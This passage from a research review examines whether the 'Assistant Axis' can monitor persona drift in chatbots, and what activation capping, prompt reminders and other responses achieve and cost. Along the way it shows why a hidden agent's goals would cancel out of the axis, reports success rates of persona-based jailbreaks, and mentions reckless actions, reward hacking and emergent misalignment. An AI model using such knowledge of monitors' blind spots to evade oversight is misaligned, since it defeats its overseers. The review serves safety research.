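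Trait vectors extracted from the Assistant may therefore describe a character less accurately as the character becomes stranger. The Assistant Axis should be less affected, because its calculation includes hundreds of characters the model has played.

### One threshold in 31 languages

A change of language can shift the reading even when the character stays the same. Yoo and colleagues found that the axis points in different directions in different languages, but their results on thresholds may matter more for a working monitor. They compared the default Assistant's position in each of 31 languages with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for Qwen 3 32B using English data. The Assistant was above the floor in English and below it in the other 30 languages.

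A company that used this floor as an alarm could therefore flag ordinary replies in French or Hindi as persona drift. A bilingual user might trigger the alarm just by switching languages. These errors would add to the false alarms, which already outnumber correct ones when harmful conversations are rare.

In languages with less text on the web, the default Assistant was generally further from the English Assistant end of the axis, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Part of this may be a real difference in character, since models comply with harmful requests more often in these languages, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state there is already closer to role-play. But the language could also shift the activations along the axis without making the model any less Assistant-like. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether lower readings predict harmful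 replies within a single language.

The distance between the Assistant and the average role also varies by language, and tends to be shorter in languages with less web text. In English it is about 23 units. If it were 10 in another language, a drop of 5 would cover half the distance in that language but only about a fifth in English. The same drop could therefore mean a mild change of tone in English and a different character in the other language.

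Chinese has the largest distance of all, at about 28, and its default Assistant is closer to the English Assistant end than that of any other non-English language. Yet the Chinese axis has an average similarity of only 0.509 to the other non-English axes, which average 0.785 with one another. Yoo and colleagues speculate that Qwen's training on politically sensitive topics gives the Chinese Assistant an extra component of rule-following, but they can't check this without access to the training data.

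The differences had only small effects on steering. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages, combining harmful requests with a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. For comparison, strong steering toward the Assistant cut the rate from 51.1% to 22.9%. The English axis therefore keeps much of its effect in other languages, and a developer might gain more from setting a separate threshold for each language than from extracting a separate axis for each.

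### Reasoning models and frontier models

The three models in *The Assistant Axis* are all dense, meaning every token passes through all of the model's main parameters. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. The researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so none of the three ran as a reasoning model, and none was a frontier model. These limitations add to the study's use of simulated users and its assumption that the axis is straight.

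Related methods work in some newer models. Zeng and colleagues extracted persona vectors from gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers, and Ye and colleagues used the same model for their role probes. So researchers could probably calculate an Assistant Axis in such models too, but these results don't show whether it would track drift over a long conversation.

Reasoning also makes it less clear which tokens to read. A model may plan in one voice and answer in another, and an average over both could hide a change in either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows that the answer alone can conceal much of a change. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on data with varying shares of harmful examples and measured how its behaviour changed on questions about self-interest. With 75% harmful data, the change was 21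 percentage points when the model answered immediately, but 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning.

In most of those runs, the model hadn't finished reasoning. Reasoning improved every version of the model, including one trained on no harmful data, whose aligned answers rose from 84% to 97% with a longer reasoning budget. With every version near the top of the scale, there was less room for differences to show, so the smaller change doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning had undone the effect of the training. This drift came from training and the researchers measured it in behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about conversations, but it suggests that a monitor should read the reasoning and the answer separately.

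For frontier models, the best evidence on drift is also behavioural. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on a long coding session and found strong and weak drifters among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't reliably prevent drift. However, the models were continuing a recorded session, not one they had produced themselves. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results from replayed and live versions of one conversation, but nobody has made the same comparison for these 23 models.

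### Harm from a model that still sounds like the Assistant

Even a perfectly stable persona reading would miss some harm. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug in a calm and methodical answer, the reading may well be normal, because that style is typical of the Assistant. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on controlling several personas in one model, describes sycophancy and made-up facts as failures that can occur while an assistant remains fluent and superficially helpful. A trait vector might detect some of these failures, but there is no particular reason to expect the Assistant Axis to do so.

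In Lu and colleagues' test, harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant end, but all the requests were openly harmful. The test didn't cover confident mistakes or harmful projects split into innocent-looking parts. Someone planning a fraud could ask for a polite letter from a bank, then a table of customer names, then a way to merge the two. Each is a bounded task, so the reading could stay normal throughout.

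Harmful training can also change a model in ways that the axis only partly captures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a cosine similarity of 0.565 between the default Assistant direction and the activity that carries the misalignment. During training, the researchers blocked only the part of this activity that doesn't overlap with the Assistant direction, and this was enough to prevent broad misalignment. The change therefore depended on activity that the Assistant direction doesn't measure.

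A monitor that watched the misalignment directions themselves could still miss much of the misalignment. Removing these directions from a model that was already misaligned reduced its rate of misaligned answers by only about a third. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's parameters may hold some aspects of the Assistant that never appear explicitly in its activations.

### Agency outside the persona

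Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might have goals of its own behind the characters it enacts. If it does, the Assistant Axis would be a poor tool for finding them, because of how researchers calculate it. Suppose a hidden agent adds the same vector u to the activations whichever character is speaking. Let a be the rest of the Assistant's average activation and r the rest of the average for the roles. The axis is then:

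(a + u) − (r + u) = a − r

The agent's contribution cancels out because it would shift every projection by the same amount, and a developer would unknowingly include that shift when setting the threshold. The agent would show up in the reading only if the agent's contribution changed during the conversation and the change lay partly along the axis. Even then, the change would look like ordinary persona drift.

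Gilg and colleagues provide some evidence against a single agent behind every character. They reasoned that probes trained on different personas might pick up a shared pull toward such an agent's preferences, and they found no clear sign of one. But the agent might not care which of two ordinary tasks the model performs, or it might choose as each persona would until something important to it was at stake. A stronger test would use choices that could matter to the agent, such as whether to allow changes to the model's future training.

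## What can be done when drift is detected, and at what cost?

Many drift alarms would be false, so a good response does little harm when the reading is wrong. The most developed response changes the model's activations as it runs, but only when the reading falls below a set threshold.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues call this method activation capping. At a chosen layer, it updates each activation vector h as follows:

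h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the floor. If the projection is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If it's below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

In the earlier toy example, the axis was (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the response at (1, 2, 3) had a projection of −1.8. With a floor of 0.5, the shortfall is 2.3, so capping adds 2.3 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) and moves the response to (2.38, 2, 1.16), which has a projection of 0.5. The response at (3, 2, 1) has a projection of 1.0, which is above the floor, so capping leaves it unchanged.

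The response at (−3, 2, 0) also projected to −1.8, and capping moves it to (−1.62, 2, −1.84). The two capped responses have the same reading but are as far apart as before, because capping changes only the part of the vector that lies along the axis. In a real model, any other differences between a demon and an angel would remain at the capped layer.

Despite its name, capping sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the technique to stop a model from exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, calls an upper limit a cap and a lower limit a floor. Anthropic prefers capping to ordinary steering because constantly pushing a model toward the Assistant could damage its other abilities.

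### Where to put the floor

Lu and colleagues chose the floor using the projections of 912,000 responses, in which the model acted either as the Assistant or as another character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best compromise between preventing harm and preserving the model's abilities.

They note that the average Assistant response also falls at roughly the 25th percentile. That's puzzling, because the Assistant is near one end of the range of roles and should rank much higher. The percentiles may count down from the Assistant end, or many of the responses may have stayed close to the Assistant.

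A floor near the Assistant's own average is high. If ordinary Assistant responses are spread evenly around that average, capping would adjust the half or so that fall below it. Most of the adjustments would be small, but this is more intervention than Anthropic's description of the method as "light-touch" suggests. The intervention would be greater in the 30 languages where Qwen's default Assistant falls below the English floor.

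Capping a single layer had too little effect to be useful. Lu and colleagues tried bands of different widths and depths and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Their results don't cover Gemma.

### What capping changed

With these settings, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50%. Given how often these attacks succeed without capping, about 26% to 35% of them would still succeed after a 60% reduction.

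Lu and colleagues checked for side effects with four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8k, 1,000 maths problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence

Overall performance didn't fall, and some settings improved it slightly. However, the researchers chose the settings using these same benchmarks and the same kind of jailbreak, and the best of many settings usually does better on the tests used to choose it than on new ones. The researchers also compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain in maths could offset a loss in emotional intelligence.

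Lu and colleagues then replayed the case conversations with capping on. Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. It hedged more when answering the user who believed in an awakened AI, and it encouraged the isolated user to connect with other people. Llama recognised another user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. They don't claim that these were the best possible replies, only that the originals were clearly worse.

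The replays kept the user's messages unchanged. A real user who got a cooler reply might calm down, argue harder or leave for another chatbot. Lu and colleagues found that the fixed messages didn't badly disrupt the flow, but the replays still can't show where the conversation would have gone.

Capping was also active from the start of each replay. A company that switched it on only after an alarm would have a harder job, because the model's earlier devoted or deluded replies would still be in the context. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model may carry its persona forward by drawing on stored information from those replies. This would be easy to test by starting the cap at the tenth turn instead of the first. Steering along other directions has sometimes had the opposite of its usual effect late in a conversation, which is another reason to run the test.

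### Fewer side effects from three attention heads

The four benchmarks might have missed some of the damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models toward and away from six traits, including evil, humour and helplessness, and had a judge model score the text's coherence. Scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU Pro, changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six traits, even when the text had become incoherent. IFEval scores fell a little, but only after the text had begun to degrade.

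Capping may not cause the same loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues saw coherence collapse fastest when they pushed the models toward extreme characters, whereas capping pushes them toward a familiar one. The capped replies that Lu and colleagues quote are also readable. But capping changes the running total of what the layers have computed, and intervening there gave Izawa and colleagues their worst results. A coherence score would therefore be a useful addition to the benchmarks.

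Izawa and colleagues instead intervene where the persona first appears. Each attention layer contains several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers calculated how much each head contributed to the layer's persona vector. In both models, the same three heads in one layer contributed most for every trait. Switching these heads off in Qwen 2.5 7B sharply reduced the trait a prompt had assigned, with no loss of coherence.

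They then compared five places to steer by how much control each gave while the coherence score stayed at 80 or above. Steering only the three heads gave the most control in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B. The three exceptions on Llama all involved making the model more evil, flattering or inaccurate, which a company correcting drift wouldn't want to do.

The method is promising for removing an unwanted manner from a model's replies, but the tests used single questions rather than long conversations. In two larger models, Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers, so the method may become less precise as models grow.

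### A pleasant persona isn't always a safe one

Steering a drifting model toward a kind and diligent character, as a developer might prefer to do, could go badly wrong, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Persona Non Grata*. They gave models 25 personality profiles, either by describing them in a prompt or by steering along directions for their traits, and tested the models on about 380 prompts from safety benchmarks.

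Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 3.8% of the time when prompted to adopt a conscientious and agreeable profile, and 81.8% of the time when steered towards the same profile. The second rate was the highest of any steered profile, including one that combined narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The unsafe answers were coherent and well organised.

Steering in general made this model much less safe, with an average rate of 61.8% across all profiles, so the conscientious character isn't responsible for the whole increase. But the choice of profile mattered a great deal, as the lowest rate was 8.7%. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the direction for conscientiousness pointed further away from refusal than that of any other trait they tested, so steering the model toward conscientiousness also steered it away from refusing.

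The reversal also appeared in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where the conscientious profile reached 60.0%, compared with 28.8% for a neutral one at the same steering strength. It didn't appear in the Qwen 3.5 models or in Gemma 3 27B, where every steered profile was between 9.5% and 11.7%.

This doesn't contradict the capping results, which came from different models and a different direction. But "conscientious" is one of the traits at the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' map, so a developer can't assume that moving toward that end is safe in every model, and can find out only by measuring refusals with the intervention on.

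Strengthening refusal directly also has problems. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, amplifying the refusal direction made 169 of 200 replies to roleplay attacks open with a refusal, up from 13. In 28 of the 200, the model refused and then complied anyway. Stronger amplification made this less common but produced garbled text. Amplifying refusal while also suppressing the assigned character worked better.

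Steering can also have the opposite of the expected effect in large models. *Section 4b* is an outside digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. It reports that steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Persona vectors for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical had the opposite effect. Diligence seems to have made Mythos Preview safer and Llama 3.1 8B more dangerous, although the tests measured different kinds of harm.

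### Reminders in the prompt

Companies that use someone else's model usually can't change its activations, but they can add text to the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with their simulated student. Four judge models rated the student's ADHD symptoms from 0 to 54 every four turns.

The researchers repeated the full persona description in some conversations and inserted a two-sentence reminder of it in others. They did this either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote a short instruction about them.

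| Text added | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift was detected | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift was detected | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When drift was detected | 18.9 | 87% |

All the groups began with an average of 26 to 28, so the character faded noticeably even with the best method. Detecting drift first gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, although it usually led to more interventions. Leins and colleagues point out that a detector can trigger an intervention only after the character has changed, while a schedule can trigger one earlier. A different threshold might do better, but the result weakens the case that a monitor's main value will be in timing interventions.

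A monitor may be more useful for deciding what to correct. But the 87% figure probably overstates how well this works. The model writing the instructions saw scores for the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so it could tell the student to show exactly the symptoms the judges were counting. A separate measure of the character would show how much of the improvement was real.

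Each reminder was in the context for only one reply, and its effect faded quickly. With the short reminder, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points over intervals with a reminder and 4.77 points over intervals without one. Some of that difference comes from the steep early decline, before the first reminder. Leaving the reminders in the conversation might work better, but it would make the context longer.

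These reminders restored an assigned character. Ding and colleagues tested a similar reminder for the default Assistant in long coding sessions. They inserted a 78-token exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of the required output format. Compliance on four new formatting tests rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of a persona worked just as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the identity reminder. Other studies of reminders should also include a placebo.

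### Starting again, or asking someone to look

The simplest response is to clear the conversation, as Microsoft did with Bing after every five turns. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Luthra found that a model could criticise a delusion well when it saw the claims without the earlier conversation. But clearing the history also removes everything useful in it. A programmer would lose hours of context, and a person who had just confided something painful would find that the chatbot had forgotten it.

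Giving the new conversation a summary of the old one would preserve some of the context, but it might bring the drift back. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the change in the model's manner persisted after the software condensed the history. A company could try a summary that kept the facts but left out the chatbot's opinions and promises, then check whether the drift reading stayed normal.

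Another option is to pass the request to a different model, as Anthropic already does for certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, explained that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some sensitive queries instead. This safeguard activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The topic of the request triggers the switch, not the persona, but a drift detector could trigger it in the same way. The replacement model would still need protection from the earlier conversation, which might draw it into the same character.

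Human review is better suited to ambiguous cases, but at five minutes each, checking the 20,780 alarms in the earlier example would take about 1,730 hours. Staff would also read thousands of harmless private conversations, many of them probably about grief, illness or relationships. A second automatic check could filter the alarms first, so that staff read fewer of these conversations.

### What users could lose

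Capping may do the most harm to users who want the model to play a character, such as novelists. Qwen kept playing the broker when capped, which suggests that a capped model can still take on a role. But none of the four benchmarks tests fiction, so they don't show how well it plays one. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed Llama's immersion feature, the model accepted the role of the elven archivist but played it badly. Capping acts on a different direction, so it may not have this effect.

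Capping's effect on emotional support is harder to judge, because some of the roles that help people also carry risks. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that mentors and supportive friends produced small short-term improvements in mood, from 0.25 to 0.75 points, in every group of participants. Romantic companions had mixed effects, and none of their reported effects was statistically significant at the 5% level. The mentor role is probably close enough to the Assistant that a capped model could still play it, but the romantic role probably isn't.

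Capping may not separate the riskier companions from the useful ones as well as this evidence alone suggests. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examined the harms that people associate with different companion roles and found that friends, like romantic partners and soulmates, were more often linked to emotional disruption. A supportive friend can improve someone's mood today and still make them more dependent over several months, which a short-term measure wouldn't show.

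Staying close to the Assistant doesn't guarantee good support either. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a grieving user who told a chatbot that they weren't going to hurt themselves and that the house was just too quiet. The chatbot repeated its crisis referral word for word. That reply might well score as normal on the Assistant Axis, and a company that checked only the score would count it as a success.

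### Who decides which persona is proper?

Capping is meant to stop a model from moving away from the Assistant, whereas *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method to stop it from moving back toward a generic default. The method trains the model's internal state, turn by turn, to stay close to the reply the assigned character would give and away from the alternatives. A company that sells AI companions might want this method while the developer of the underlying model wants capping, and both could describe their work as preventing persona drift.

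Activations may show that a chatbot has stopped sounding like the Assistant, but not whether it should have. That depends on what the user asked for, what the company promised and who might get hurt. A reasonable compromise would be to let adults openly choose fiction or companionship, lower the floor for those conversations, and keep separate checks for harmful requests and signs of crisis.

In the conversation about AI consciousness, Lu and colleagues preferred the capped model's measured answers and thought a nuanced reply was better than flatly denying any possibility of experience. Many people would agree, but that is a position on a disputed question. A company that sets the floor also influences which position its chatbot takes, and users can't see this.

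Users have already objected strongly to a hidden intervention by Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier AI development, using methods such as steering vectors, without telling the user. After the backlash, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours and switched to visibly passing such requests to another model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version described the original safeguard. Capping a distressed user's chatbot has a much more sympathetic purpose, but it would also change the replies without the user knowing.

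### Are developers using persona readings?

There is no clear public report of a developer using persona readings to monitor a deployed chatbot. Anthropic supported the research on both persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, but it describes monitoring with persona vectors as something developers could do. Its public version of capping is a research demonstration in which visitors can compare an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a capped one.

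Anthropic's recent models have other kinds of monitoring and safeguards. The system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mention monitoring of the models' use inside the company, which is different from tracking a persona in customers' conversations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of that release's system card, has a section on tests of the model's internals but none on persona monitoring.

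Anthropic has used related tools before release. Its researchers used persona vectors to help investigate why Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions, and they used emotion probes for the welfare section of the system card. This work is easier to fit into a release process than live monitoring because researchers can spend days examining a surprising reading before deciding what it means.

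Less is publicly known about other companies. OpenAI, Google or a maker of companion apps could be reading personas in live conversations without having announced it, and so could Anthropic.
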